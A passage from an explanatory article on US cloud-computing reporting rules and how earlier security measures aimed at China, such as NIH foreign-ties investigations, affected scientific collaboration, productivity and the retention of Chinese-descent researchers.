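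Universities have resisted this kind of rule before. In 2005 Commerce considered basing some controls on a researcher's country of birth. A Canadian citizen born in Iran, for example, could have needed a licence to use certain laboratory equipment. Commerce received more than 300 comments, many from universities that objected to the burden and to treating colleagues differently by birthplace, and it withdrew the idea in 2006. Rules based on a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent are much less objectionable, but a provider that can't work out who owns a customer may well use names and birthplaces instead.

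### What earlier security measures did to science

No study could have measured how cloud reporting affects research yet, because the general reporting requirement never took effect and the November rule is too new. The closest evidence concerns other American measures aimed at China, most of which were more frightening for individual scientists than a report about a cloud account would be.

In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health began investigating researchers' undisclosed foreign ties. Jia and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) studied the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other countries. After the investigations began, scientists with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others, particularly in fields that had worked most with China.

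This design controls for anything that affected all international collaboration equally, such as a general fall in travel. But it can't fully separate the effects of the investigations from those of other problems between the United States and China after 2018, including the trade war and the pandemic.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn et al., 2024) found that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Researchers in China also cited American work less, with no clear loss of productivity. Anti-Chinese sentiment seemed to reduce the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 per cent. If the same pattern held for computing, the United States would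 bear most of the losses.

Fear probably explains part of this. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 42 per cent said they were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigns for these scientists, ran the survey, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer it.

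Cloud reports should have a much smaller effect than criminal investigations. Under the November rule, a typical academic would never appear in a licence application, and under the 2024 proposal a university's cloud provider would normally record only the institution and one senior official. But the scientists in these studies changed their behaviour though investigators contacted very few of them. A physicist in Ohio who hears that the government now monitors Chinese use of American chips may drop a co-author in Hefei without checking whether their work meets the reporting threshold.
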